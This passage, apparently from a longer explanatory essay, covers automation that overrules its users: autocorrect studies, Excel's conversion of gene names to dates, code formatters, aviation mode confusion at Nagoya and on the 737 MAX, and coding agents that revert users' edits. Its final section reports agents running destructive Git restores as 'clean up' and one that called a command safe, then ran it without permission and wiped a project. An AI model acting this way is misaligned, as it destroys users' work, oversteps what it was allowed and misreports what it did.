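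In a pilot with 12 people, the new backspace made no significant difference to typing speed, which was 22.7 words per minute with it and 23.5 without. The phrases were short and the software underlined errors straight away, so people rarely had a distant error to go back to. *Evaluation of a Smart-Restorable Backspace Technique to Facilitate Text Entry Error Correction* (Arif, Kim and colleagues, 2016) reports a later experiment that concentrated on errors people had overlooked. The new backspace made typing faster and reduced operations per character, and most participants preferred it to the one on their own tablets.

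The technique works better for slips than for false corrections, though, because it finds errors by looking for words that aren't in the dictionary. If autocorrect has changed "Thon" to "then", the fourth tap will skip it. If the user has kept "Thon", the fourth tap may stop there and treat the name as the mistake, unless she has told the keyboard to accept it.

When autocorrect wrongly replaces what someone typed with a valid word, the mistake is easier to find if the keyboard marks what it changed. *WiseType* (Alharbi, Arif and colleagues, 2019) describes a tablet keyboard that underlines its corrections in grey. Tapping an underlined word opens a menu with up to six alternatives, one of which restores the original. Another menu lets the user add an unlisted word to the dictionary, so the keyboard stops treating it as a misspelling.

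Their first design highlighted the keyboard's corrections in colour, but people took the highlighted words for mistakes and spent extra time on them, and some forgot what the colours meant. The researchers therefore kept the highlights for errors and marked corrections with the less conspicuous underline. In the main experiment, with 12 people, typing was faster and more accurate with WiseType than with a conventional keyboard that used the same correction software. But WiseType also checked grammar and had a faster way to delete text, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from marking the corrections.

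### Why grammar correction counts some errors four times

The rule that picks the most probable word treats a false correction as no worse than a missed one, so it replaces "Thon" whenever another word is even slightly more probable. Researchers who build grammar correctors score their systems differently, penalizing false corrections more than missed ones.

They use two measures. *Precision* is the share of a system's changes that were right, and *recall* is the share of the text's errors that it fixed. A formula called the F-score combines them:

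Fβ = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

When β is 1, precision and recall count equally. Grammar-correction research usually sets β to 0.5, which favours precision. The CoNLL shared task, a well-known competition, switched from F1 to F0.5 in 2014. Its organisers reasoned that users will accept a grammar checker only if its proposals are highly accurate, and that proposing a wrong correction is worse than proposing none.

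Suppose a text contains 100 errors. A cautious system makes 50 changes, of which 40 are right, so its precision is 80% and its recall 40%. A bold system makes 200 changes, of which 80 are right, so its precision is 40% and its recall 80%. Both have an F1 of 0.53, but the cautious system's F0.5 is 0.67 and the bold one's is 0.44.

Researchers often describe F0.5 as giving precision twice the weight of recall. The preference is stronger than that when expressed in individual errors. With R for right changes, W for wrong changes and M for missed errors, the formula becomes

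F0.5 = 1.25·R / (1.25·R + W + 0.25·M)

so each wrong change counts four times as much as each missed error. The bold system fixed 40 more errors than the cautious one, but it also made 120 wrong changes instead of 10.

F0.5's four-to-one weighting is a convention that nobody derived from the harm false corrections do. F0.5 is also a way of scoring systems, so it doesn't oblige a finished product to hold back from making corrections. And it penalises a false correction only when the people who mark up the test text recognise it as false. If they mark "she don't know" as wrong in a story whose narrator speaks that way, a system gains credit for changing the author's deliberate choice.

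### Gene names that turned into dates

Microsoft Excel's best-known false correction turned the names of several human genes into dates. Excel converts text that looks like a date into one, which saves time for people who type dates, but it changed gene names such as SEPT2 and MARCH1 to 2-Sep and 1-Mar. It also treated some laboratory identifiers as numbers in scientific notation, displaying 2310009E13 as 2.31E+13.

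Scientists first described Excel's changes to gene names in 2004. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) used software they had written to search the spreadsheets published with papers, and confirmed the results by opening the files. They covered 18 journals over 11 years and found 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files. In 704 of those papers (19.6%), Excel had altered at least one gene name.

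Autocorrect changes a word in a sentence that its author may reread, but Excel may change one row out of thousands, without notice, in a file that other scientists will reuse. Of the 987 damaged files that Ziemann and colleagues found, 166 contained no other information that would let a reader recover the original names. At that time, users could not turn the conversion off permanently.

The software could have used the rest of the column as evidence. "MARCH1" alone in a cell could be a gene or a date, but in a column of several hundred gene names it is clearly a gene. Ziemann and colleagues' search program treated a column as a list of genes if at least five of its first 20 entries were gene names, and only ten of the files it flagged were false alarms.

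After the 2016 paper drew a lot of attention, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, expected to find fewer errors. They searched open-access genomics articles from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 with Excel gene lists, or 30.9%. The rate was about the same each year. It was higher than the earlier 19.6% partly because they searched a wider range of journals and also caught dates that had later turned into five-digit numbers, which is how spreadsheets store dates internally.

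They also found that the conversion depends on the computer's language settings. AGO2 became 2 August, probably on computers set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, and TAMM41 apparently became "Jan-41" because the Finnish for January is *tammikuu*. A scientist who had learned to watch for SEPT and MARCH would have had no reason to suspect either name.

Some scientists reply that a few garbled names rarely affect a paper's conclusions. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledge this argument but see the names as a visible sign of errors that spreadsheets produce without warning and that reviewers are unlikely to find.

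In 2020, before Excel changed, the committee that names human genes announced new symbols for those that it converted to dates. For example, SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. According to *HGNChelper*, a paper on software that repairs gene names, the committee has now changed every symbol that Excel would turn into a date. These changes cover only human genes in English. When Abeysooriya and colleagues ran the gene names of all the animals, plants, fungi and other complex organisms in a large public database through Excel, 1,544 names from 104 groups of organisms still came out as dates.

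Old names also remain in old files. *Gene Updater*, which presents another repair tool, reports that 28 of 81 files with gene names still contained dates. The files came from papers published in June 2022, almost two years after the announcement.

On 19 October 2023, Microsoft gave Excel users a way to turn off automatic data conversions, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023). Excel's product manager, Fifadra, explains in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* that users can now disable each kind of conversion separately. They can also have Excel warn them before it converts numbers in a file they are opening, with the option to open the file once without the conversion.

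The conversions are on by default, so the setting to turn them off helps people who already know about the problem. The setting also doesn't apply while a macro, a small program inside the spreadsheet, is running. Excel protects an entry by storing it as text, so it may mark the cell with a green triangle and the error message "Number stored as text". Fifadra tells users to expect this warning and dismiss it.

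### Formatters and the layout of code

Code formatters overrule people far more often than autocorrect or Excel, and many programmers run one every time they save a file. A formatter reads a program into a tree that represents its structure, then prints it back out with indentation, spacing and line breaks set by fixed rules. Gofmt does this for Go, Black for Python, and Prettier for JavaScript and several other languages.

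Take a programmer who writes a short Python list with one item per line, because she finds it easier to read:

```python
colours = [
    "red",
    "green",
    "blue"
]
```

Black puts the list on a single line because it fits. If she splits it again, Black rejoins it at the next save. To her, this looks just like the thermostat counteracting the effect of the open window.

Black does let her keep one item per line if she types a comma after "blue", where Python allows one but doesn't need it. Its documentation calls this the *magic trailing comma*. Prettier has a similar rule for JavaScript objects, which are lists of named values in curly brackets. If the programmer starts a new line between the opening bracket and the first name, Prettier leaves the object spread over several lines. Otherwise, it puts the object on one line if it fits.

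Both markers are quick to type and don't change what the program does. But they don't show whether the programmer or the formatter added them, much as the ownership records in Kubernetes don't always distinguish one user from another. When a list is too long for one line, Black splits it and adds the trailing comma itself. If the programmer later deletes most of the items, the comma remains, and Black keeps the list split as if she had asked for it. Prettier likewise inserts a line break when an object grows too long, and then preserves that break as if she had chosen it.

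For layouts that no rule would produce, Black recognises a pair of comments:

```python
# fmt: off
identity = [
    1, 0, 0,
    0, 1, 0,
    0, 0, 1,
]
# fmt: on
```

The programmer has arranged nine numbers in a square because they represent a square. Without the "off" and "on" comments, Black would put each number on its own line, or all nine on one line if she removed the final comma. Between the comments, it leaves her layout unchanged. Prettier has a similar comment that protects the next piece of code. Gofmt has no such comment, but it has less need for one because it mostly keeps the programmer's line breaks and standardises the spacing around them.

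Each of these markers makes formatting less uniform. The ideal formatter would turn any two programs that differ only in layout into identical text. If the result depends on a comma or line break that somebody typed, two programmers can again produce different layouts for the same list and disagree about which is better. Black therefore has an option to ignore the magic trailing comma, and Prettier has added one to ignore the first line break.

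### Removing an import

A formatter's false corrections do little harm because layout rarely affects what a program does. Before Black saves a reformatted program, it compares the program's structure with the original's, and it leaves the file unchanged if they differ in anything beyond a few harmless details. The programmer may dislike the new layout, but her program still works as she wrote it.

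Many editors run other automatic repairs at the same moment, and some of these lack that safeguard. A common one deletes unused *imports*, the lines at the top of a file that make code from elsewhere available. Suppose a programmer adds an import and, out of habit, saves the file before writing the code that needs it. Nothing in the file uses the import yet, so the tool deletes it.

The import is unused, but the tool can't distinguish it from one left over from last year's code, which she would be glad to lose, because the file doesn't show what she is going to do next. A team can avoid most of these cases by running the deletion later, for instance when the programmer records a finished change, because by then a new import will normally be in use.

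Goimports, a companion to gofmt, also adds missing imports, so it will often restore the line once she has written the rest. But it has to guess which package she wants. Go's standard library contains two packages called "template", only one of which protects web pages against malicious input. If she had chosen the safe one and the tool brought back the other, her program might still run, but with a security hole she had taken care to avoid.

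Deleting an import can also change what a program does, even if the program never mentions the library again. In Python, importing a file runs the code in it, and programmers sometimes import a file only to run that code, for example to register a plug-in. They can mark the line with a comment that makes the checking tool skip it. In Go, programmers mark such an import by putting an underscore before the library's name. Neither marker is likely to appear by accident, so both are better evidence of what the programmer meant than Black's comma is.

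### Agreeing to be overruled

The strongest argument for formatters is that the people they overrule have agreed to it. According to its documentation, people who use Black agree to give up control over the details of layout. In return, a team stops arguing about where brackets go. Its members can review each other's work more easily, because a list of changes no longer mixes real edits with one person's preferred spacing.

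This agreement works because formatters' rules are public and produce the same result for everyone, so a programmer soon learns what will happen when she saves. If she objects to a rule, she can propose a change to the project's settings, which apply to the whole team. But the woman writing to Mr Thon may never have chosen autocorrect. She can't look up which names it will replace or propose a change to its rules, and it may behave differently as it learns.

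But a team's agreement to use a formatter has limits. A programmer who joins the project has to accept the formatter whether or not she would have voted for it. And a team that agreed to let a tool control layout hasn't agreed to let it delete working lines. This difference is easy to overlook because a team can set formatting and automatic repairs to run on the same save, so a programmer gets both even though she may have agreed only to formatting.

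## What happens when people do not expect the machine to reverse them?

A programmer who uses a formatter soon learns what will happen each time she saves. Other machines respond to the same action differently at different times, so their users may not know what to expect.

One rainy night, the researcher Asaf Degani set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot that the cruise control was on. At his exit he lifted his foot, planning to coast along the ramp and take the bend at the end slowly. When the car slowed to just below 40 mph, the cruise control took effect again, and he lost control as the car sped into an intersection. Luckily, it was empty.

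Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, use this incident to explain modes. A *mode* is a state of a machine that determines what a given input will do. With the cruise control off, lifting your foot slows the car. If you have been overriding it with the accelerator, lifting your foot slows the car only to the set speed, and then the controller takes over. Degani's error was *mode confusion*, in which the user's belief about the machine's mode differs from its actual mode. The jolt was an *automation surprise*: the machine did something its operator did not expect. (The term also covers a machine that fails to do what its operator expected.)

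The switches on the driver's dashboard looked the same whether the cruise control was on with no speed set or still set to 40 while he drove faster. Even a perfect understanding of the system would not have saved him unless he also remembered what he had done ten miles earlier.

### The pilots' questions

Most of the research on such surprises comes from aviation. In the 1980s, Earl Wiener studied airline crews who were getting used to computerised cockpits and found them asking "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?" In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) add remarks from their own studies, including "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" and "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

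Woods and Sarter found that automation is most likely to surprise a user when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, she has gaps in her understanding of how it works (her *mental model*), and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews generally discovered the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, not from their displays. For example, a pilot might find out that the autopilot was in the wrong mode only when the aircraft flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off, which left less time to recover.

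### What twenty pilots expected

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well pilots could predict their automation. Twenty airline pilots each spent about an hour flying a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on regular services, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the participants did. The researchers also questioned the pilots during quiet parts of the flight.

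Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any one routine task, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. They did much worse on unusual events. Just before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon it at 40 knots with the autothrottle, which sets engine power, switched on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle moves the throttles back to take-off power even if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Above 64 knots, pulling the throttles back is enough.

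Sixteen of the 20 described pulling the throttles back, reversing the engines' thrust and braking, without mentioning the autothrottle. When the researchers asked about it, three realised they had left out a step, and two others said they might hold the throttles back by hand. One of the four who had said at once that they would disconnect the autothrottle thought doing so was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

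The pilots also struggled to leave the automatic approach mode, which steers the aircraft down towards the runway. Only three could name all three ways to leave it, and seven could not name any. In another test, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the descent. The matching symbols vanished from the display, but some pilots who were looking straight at it took several minutes to notice.

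The figure of 16 out of 20 is not an estimate of how often real attempts would fail, because the pilots only described what they would do. In a real aircraft, they might feel the throttles move and hold them back, though Sarter and Woods doubt that pilots who did not understand the autothrottle would realize in time that they needed to. The sample was also small, and every pilot flew the same type of aircraft.

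A larger study suggests that experience does not close these gaps. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of events in which working automation did something unexpected, and asked them to explain the events. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. When an aircraft overshot the radio beam leading to the runway, 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. The share fell to 49% when an aircraft kept climbing after the pilot had entered a new altitude, and to 21% when one missed the height limits on a programmed descent. Pilots with more flying hours or more experience of automation did not do significantly better.

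Mauro and colleagues think the difference is how closely the automation resembles manual flying. A pilot who turns too late by hand will also overshoot the beam, so the autopilot's behaviour makes sense to her. Manual flying has no equivalent of an autopilot that stops responding to a new altitude because it has already begun to level off.

### Finding a surprise before anyone flies

A similar altitude problem surprised a captain in a NASA simulator study of the DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. Air traffic control told him to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. He entered 5,000 on the autopilot, which armed *altitude capture*, the function that levels the aircraft off at the chosen height. As the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed altitude capture.

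A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to make the aircraft climb faster. This took the autopilot out of levelling-off mode. Altitude capture was no longer armed, so nothing remained to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as the aircraft passed through his chosen altitude at about 4,000 feet per minute. He then intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

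It had in fact armed, but the autopilot had since disarmed it, and the only sign was that the letters ALT had disappeared from a small window. The captain had deliberately set a limit, then unknowingly cancelled it when he adjusted the climb rate.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, shows how a computer can find this problem from a description of the design. He describes the autopilot as a *state machine*, a list of the states it can be in and the events that move it from one to another. He then describes the pilot's simpler mental model the same way. A program runs the two side by side through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which they no longer match.

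Rushby's autopilot has two variables. One is its mode, which can be vertical speed, airspeed, levelling off or altitude hold, and the other is whether altitude capture is armed. The aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude if capture is armed or if the autopilot is already levelling off.

The pilot's mental model has a single variable, which is whether he expects the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude. Once he arms capture, he expects it to stop unless he disarms capture himself. For the two to agree, this has to be true after every event:

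pilot expects a stop = (capture is armed, or the mode is levelling off)

The program found a sequence that breaks the rule in 0.24 seconds, on an ordinary computer of the late 1990s:

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft stop? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
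| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot changes the climb rate | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

When the aircraft nears its target altitude, the autopilot disarms capture without the pilot knowing. This does no harm yet, because he still correctly predicts that the aircraft will stop. A simplified mental model causes a surprise only when it leads to a wrong prediction, which in this case happens after he changes the climb rate.

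Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer, who had analysed the same case by hand, suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby put their change into his model, the program found a new surprise, in which a pilot would disarm capture by telling the autopilot to hold its present height for a while. Rushby fixed that too, and the program then found that pressing the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off would disarm capture without stopping the levelling off.

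For simplicity, he then made the autopilot ignore the capture button during levelling-off. The program checked all seven states that the revised system could reach and found no disagreement. However, his change also makes the mental model ignore the button at that point, so the result assumes a pilot who knows that pressing it does nothing. A pilot who doesn't know this and presses the button will expect it to cancel the levelling-off, and will be surprised when it doesn't.

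Rushby says he has no idea whether his description matches the real autopilot. He also can't observe a pilot's mental model directly, but argues that a plausible one is enough to find designs that can lead to errors. His method shows that a surprise is possible, but not how often it will happen. A simulator study can help estimate how often, but it covers only the situations its crews encounter.

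### Nagoya, 1994

The autopilot in the next case worked against the pilots for half a minute. A pilot raises or lowers an airliner's nose with the *elevators*, hinged flaps at the back of the tail. They are attached to the *stabiliser*, the horizontal part of the tail, which can also tilt. Tilting it, called trimming, normally spares the pilot from constantly pushing or pulling on the controls. The stabiliser is much larger than the elevators, so each degree of tilt has more effect.

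*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, is the official account of a China Airlines Airbus A300's approach to Nagoya on 26 April 1994. The first officer was flying by hand when, at 8:14 p.m., he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which puts the automation into a mode for abandoning the landing and climbing away. Engine power rose, and the aircraft levelled off above its proper path. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode and bring the aircraft back down.

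Thirteen seconds after the slip, both autopilots came on. The cockpit recording contains no clear announcement of this, and the investigators could not establish which pilot had engaged them or whether he meant to. The autopilots were still in go-around mode and began to raise the nose with the stabiliser while the first officer was pushing it down with the elevators. In about 18 seconds the stabiliser moved from 5.3 degrees nose-up to 12.3, close to its limit.

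At first the two efforts roughly cancelled out, and when the first officer reduced power, the aircraft began to descend towards its normal path. But the stabiliser soon had more effect than the elevators, and the nose rose while the speed fell. After half a minute the first officer disconnected the autopilots, but the stabiliser stayed where the autopilots had moved it. He told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down, yeah."

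Next, an automatic protection against stalling increased the engine power, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and pushed the control column fully forward, but the nose kept rising. "How come like this?" he said, and gave up the landing. He applied full power to go around, and the aircraft climbed more and more steeply until it stalled and fell beside the runway. The whole sequence took 100 seconds, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

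The automation was carrying out a command that the first officer had given by accident. In thermostat terms, his slip changed the reference state, and the autopilots then counteracted his deliberate attempts to descend. The captain knew about the slip almost at once, but the crew failed to reverse it. They probably pressed the landing mode button, which did not work on its own. To leave go-around mode, they first had to select other modes for both the aircraft's direction and vertical path.

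The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission gives three possible reasons why the captain kept telling the first officer to push. He may not have known that the autopilots were on, he may have thought the first officer had already left go-around mode, or he may have believed that a pilot could overpower the autopilot, as his experience on Boeing 747s suggested. The A300 did let pilots help the autopilot by pushing or pulling while it was lining up with the approach path, but in go-around mode the same push drove the aircraft out of trim. The manual warned against this, but the investigators found the manual hard to understand and the aircraft's warnings of stabiliser movement inadequate.

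### The 737 MAX

A similar struggle took place on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, but this time the pilots had never heard of the system they were working against. Boeing had added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the aircraft would handle like the previous 737. In some conditions, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose.

Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, draw on the official investigations to compare how the machine worked with what a pilot would believe about it. A switch under the cockpit floor stops the electric trim motor if the pilot moves the control column in the opposite direction to the trim. If the autopilot wrongly trims the nose down, for example, pulling back stops it. But Boeing designed MCAS to act while a pilot was pulling back, so the switch did nothing when MCAS was active. Whether pulling back stopped the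 trim therefore depended on which program was moving it, and a pilot who did not know which one could not predict the result.

On Lion Air 610, a faulty sensor on the left side misread the angle at which the wings met the air. The captain's control column began to shake during take-off and kept shaking, warning of a stall that was not happening. When the crew retracted the flaps, they unknowingly armed MCAS, which used the same faulty reading and trimmed the nose down. The captain ordered the flaps partly out again, which would have kept MCAS off, and trimmed the nose back up with a switch on his control column. Then the flaps went up again, for reasons the cockpit transcript does not show.

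MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the captain trimmed the nose back up. He kept the aircraft flying safely but never said what he was doing. He then asked the first officer to take the controls. The first officer did not use the trim switch enough to counter MCAS, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

The captain had found a correction that worked but did not know what it was counteracting, which may be why he did not pass it on. His 21 corrections were strong evidence that he didn't want the nose down, yet MCAS kept activating. By contrast, the pressure-sensitive keyboard described earlier stopped overriding its user after a single correction.

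A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in March 2019. Its crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had recently reviewed the procedure for disabling it. The crash shows that a briefing doesn't always prevent an accident, though a single case can't tell us how much such training helps.

### How often modes play a part

Nagoya was one of several events that led the US aviation regulator to study how crews work with automation (FAA, 1996). *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) updated that study with newer accidents, incident reports and observations of ordinary flights. The working group's members came from regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions and universities, and included Sarter and Woods.

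The group found mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents it reviewed. In more than half, official investigators had found that pilots were "out of the control loop", meaning too detached from the flying to take over when necessary. In about a quarter, pilots were overconfident in the automation. These categories overlap, and the percentages don't show that automation caused the accidents, which usually had several contributing factors.

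Modes also caused trouble on ordinary flights. Pilots' use of modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings that observers gave crews for their use of automation during the climb or the descent and landing. According to the same report, automated systems had made flying much safer overall, and the accident rate at the time was the lowest ever.

### Training, displays or fewer modes

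Woods and Sarter treat these accidents as failures of coordination between crew and machine, which designers and trainers both have to address. They reject two other diagnoses. Designers told them that the equipment had "performed as designed" and that the human behaviour was "erratic". On this view, the pilots need better training. Other critics conclude that aircraft have too much automation.

Mauro and colleagues make the fullest case for training. They argue that the automation has to be complex because flying is, and that pilots currently learn too many fixed procedures and too little about how the system works. For each mode, they want pilots to learn what it controls, what data it uses, what target it pursues, and what it does on reaching or missing the target. Their survey found gaps in pilots' knowledge, which supports their criticism of current training, but it did not test a deeper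 course. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they lacked the time to teach the systems they already had.

Better displays would have helped Degani, whose dashboard did not show the fact he needed. But showing the mode is not always enough. At Nagoya, the display showed GO AROUND, and the captain repeatedly told the first officer about it. They lacked a clear warning that the stabiliser was moving and an obvious way out. The 2013 working group found that crews on ordinary flights could also become confused, even when they announced and cross-checked their modes correctly. The crews who avoided confusion had thought ahead about what each mode would do.

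The group recommends better training and procedures in the near term. In the longer term, it wants designers to reduce the number and complexity of modes as the pilot experiences them, and to give better feedback when a mode changes. This order makes sense because airlines can retrain crews much sooner than they can replace aircraft. Rushby's example shows that simplifying one part of a design can create a surprise elsewhere.

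Comparing the machine with the user's mental model can help designers choose between these remedies. The rule about the autothrottle below 64 knots is short, and the airspeed is on display, so a pilot can learn it. Training can't help a driver read a cruise-control setting that the dashboard doesn't show, so the display has to change. Rushby also suggests a test for excessive complexity: if even the simplest mental model that predicts the machine correctly needs many states, people probably can't use the machine reliably, and the designers should remove some modes.

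### What carries over to software assistants

The developer whose timeout went back to 30 seconds faced all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions. The agent changed a line she hadn't asked it to touch, she had to guess what rule it was following, and its reply didn't mention the change. If it was working from a stale copy of her file, she was also in the position Degani describes. Her screen would have looked the same whether or not the agent had read her edit, but its next write would have kept her 90-second timeout only if it had.

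An old instruction file can act like a forgotten mode. A developer who has forgotten what the file says has no reason to expect a request for one new feature to also make the agent rewrite working code, as Codex CLI sometimes did in the experiment described earlier.

Switching an assistant off may not be enough either. When the first officer at Nagoya disconnected the autopilots, the stabiliser stayed where they had left it. Similarly, a developer who stops an agent halfway through a task has to find and undo whatever the agent has already changed.

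The Nagoya crew had 100 seconds between the slip and the crash, while a developer usually has time to stop, compare versions of a file and restore the one she wants. But a pilot feels the nose rise within seconds, and a developer may not notice a silent reversal for weeks. She therefore needs to be told promptly about the reversal more than she needs a fast way to intervene.

Airline pilots have simulators, manuals, checklists and a colleague in the next seat. Most people who use a software assistant have none of these, and its behaviour may change with the next update. If trained crews can't reliably predict their automation, designers of assistants shouldn't expect users to make up for hidden states by learning the rules.

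Rushby's method applies only partly to AI agents. An autopilot's modes follow fixed rules that a program can check exhaustively. So do parts of the harness, the software around an agent's language model. A program could check, for instance, whether a tool can ever write to a file that has changed since the agent last read it. But the model itself may restore a line in one run and leave it alone in the next, and no short list of states describes its behavior. Researchers have to run the agent many times to measure how often it restores the line.

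## Why do coding agents revert their users' edits?

A language model works from a transcript, not directly from the files on the developer's disk. The harness adds to this transcript each time the agent opens a file, runs a command or receives a message. In the timeout example, the transcript contains the code the agent wrote, including the line that sets 30 seconds. When the developer changes that line to 90 in her editor, the change isn't added to the transcript, and her next message mentions only a progress bar.

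The agent can now bring back the 30 without ever learning about the 90, or it can see the 90 and remove it.

### Writing from an old copy

In *SyncMind*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) call an agent *out of sync* when its copy of the code is out of date. In their basic case, a human updates the code while an agent is working on its own task, and the agent then acts on what it knew when it started.

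The stale copy does no damage until the agent writes to the file:

| Step | Event | Timeout in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the file | 30 |
| 2 | The developer opens the file in her editor | 30 |
| 3 | The developer saves her change | 90 |
| 4 | The agent saves its own copy, with a progress bar added | 30 |

Programmers call this the *lost-update problem*. Both writers started from a correct file and made a sensible change, but the second to save was working from an older copy and overwrote the first one's change. If the agent saves first and the developer then saves from an editor window she opened earlier, the agent's progress bar disappears instead.

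Step 4 restores the 30 only because the agent replaced the whole file. Many harnesses also have a narrower tool that finds a passage the model specifies and replaces it with another. If the agent uses this tool to insert a progress bar further down, the 90 survives even though the agent has never seen it. If the passage to find includes the old timeout line, the tool finds no match and returns an error, which gives the agent a reason to read the file again. STORM, a system from *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), is stricter and rejects any write based on an outdated view.

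Some forum replies describe agents working from out-of-date transcripts. In *Need guidance on how to handle manual changes to files*, a Cursor user asks why the agent keeps reverting manual changes. A reply explains that direct edits are not part of the chat session, so the agent usually has no information about them. In *Prompt does not actually result in any code changes*, a reply on Google's developer forum similarly says that after a manual edit in AI Studio, the model still works from the last version it generated. That user had a different problem, though, because later requests stopped changing the code at all. Google has since released a fix.

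Rereading the file may not be enough if the agent also relies on a search index. According to *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026), an agent's views of a repository don't all update at the same time after an edit. The agent could open the file and find 90, then run a search that still returns 30, and write a change that uses both values.

### Seeing the change and undoing it

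Cursor's agent sometimes overwrites the user's edits even though it receives a list of them. In *Editor can lose/overwrite code during iterative edits*, Cursor's team calls this "a known pattern" and says it can happen even when the new request is unrelated to the edited code. The team advises users to say in their next message which changes they made by hand and to tell the agent not to touch them.

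An experiment with pairs of agents suggests that showing an agent a list of edits might not protect those edits. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests affecting the same code and had them take turns. In some runs, each agent could see the history of the other's edits. The researchers counted an overwrite when an agent removed at least half of the lines the other had just added. They expected the history to discourage reversals, but overwrites rose from 15% of handovers without it to 30% with it.

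The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the other agent's edits for a failed attempt at their own task. An agent that saw only the current files sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it. In the timeout example, an agent that sees the 90 only in the file may take it for part of the program. If the 90 appears in a list of recent changes, the agent may check it against the request for a progress bar, which gives no reason for it.

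Kubernetes also records who changed what, but its server uses the record to refuse conflicting writes. In the experiment, the record only gave the model more to interpret. The experiment may exaggerate the problem for users, though, because the researchers chose tasks that required coordination. Many of the requests called for incompatible changes to the same lines, whereas a developer's new timeout, for example, doesn't conflict with adding a progress bar.

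The history also gave agents an easy way to restore their own work. When the agents had several turns each, one sometimes removed lines that the other then put back. When agents had the history, they used Git commands that restore an earlier version in 31% of those cases, compared with 7% when they didn't have it.

Agents can revert their users' edits while tidying up. In *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that if anyone changes, adds or moves files while Codex CLI is working, Codex restores them to the last commit as "clean up". A commit is a snapshot that a programmer has chosen to record. If a developer's last commit has a timeout of 30 and she has since changed it to 90 without committing, restoring the file removes that change and every other uncommitted edit in it, and Git usually can't recover them.

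An agent can have a good reason to clean up, such as removing test code it added while looking for a bug. But restoring the last commit is a poor way to do this, because it can also erase the developer's uncommitted work. Zhang Yao cites a report that Claude assured a user a command was safe, then ran it without permission, resetting the whole project and destroying hours of work.

### What the user reports can show

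The thread *Annoying agent behavior* on Cursor's forum describes almost the same problem as the timeout example. A user changes a configuration value or a file path, asks for some other work, and finds that the agent has changed it back. One person replies that this happens every time, and another that it happens too rarely to work out what triggers it. Users of other products have posted the same complaint, about Qoder in *Manual Code Edits Lost Between Agent Prompts* and on the forum of the web-hosting company Vercel in *When I manually edit the code then use the chatbot*.

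These reports, together with the Cursor team's replies, are good evidence that the problem affects more than one product. They can't show how common it is, because people rarely post about edits that survived. They are also weak evidence about causes, since the user usually sees only the final file. Some of the reports are also wrong. One user withdrew *Claude reverts code for no reason* as a "false alarm" after realising that the complaint involved different parts of the code.

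### Working at the same time

Most of these complaints concern edits made between requests, while the agent was idle. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) also saw developers try to work while the agent was running. They observed 19 Microsoft developers using Cursor's agent on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in projects the developers had worked on before.

Cursor lets people edit while the agent works, but for 84% of their requests the developers watched it instead. One who did write code alongside the agent found that the agent had duplicated part of the fix, and had to reject its changes. Another waited in order to see clearly what the agent had changed. A third thought the agent was on the wrong track but let it finish, saying, "I am scared it will break something". Agents could also disrupt work without editing code. One developer was reading a test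 log when the agent ran new tests and deleted it.

Waiting may make developers less likely to resolve an issue. Excluding four issues they dropped for unrelated reasons, developers resolved 11 of the 14 issues in which they wrote some code by hand, compared with 5 of the 15 in which they wrote none. This doesn't prove that writing code helped, because the issues differed in difficulty and developers may have written code where they could already see the answer.

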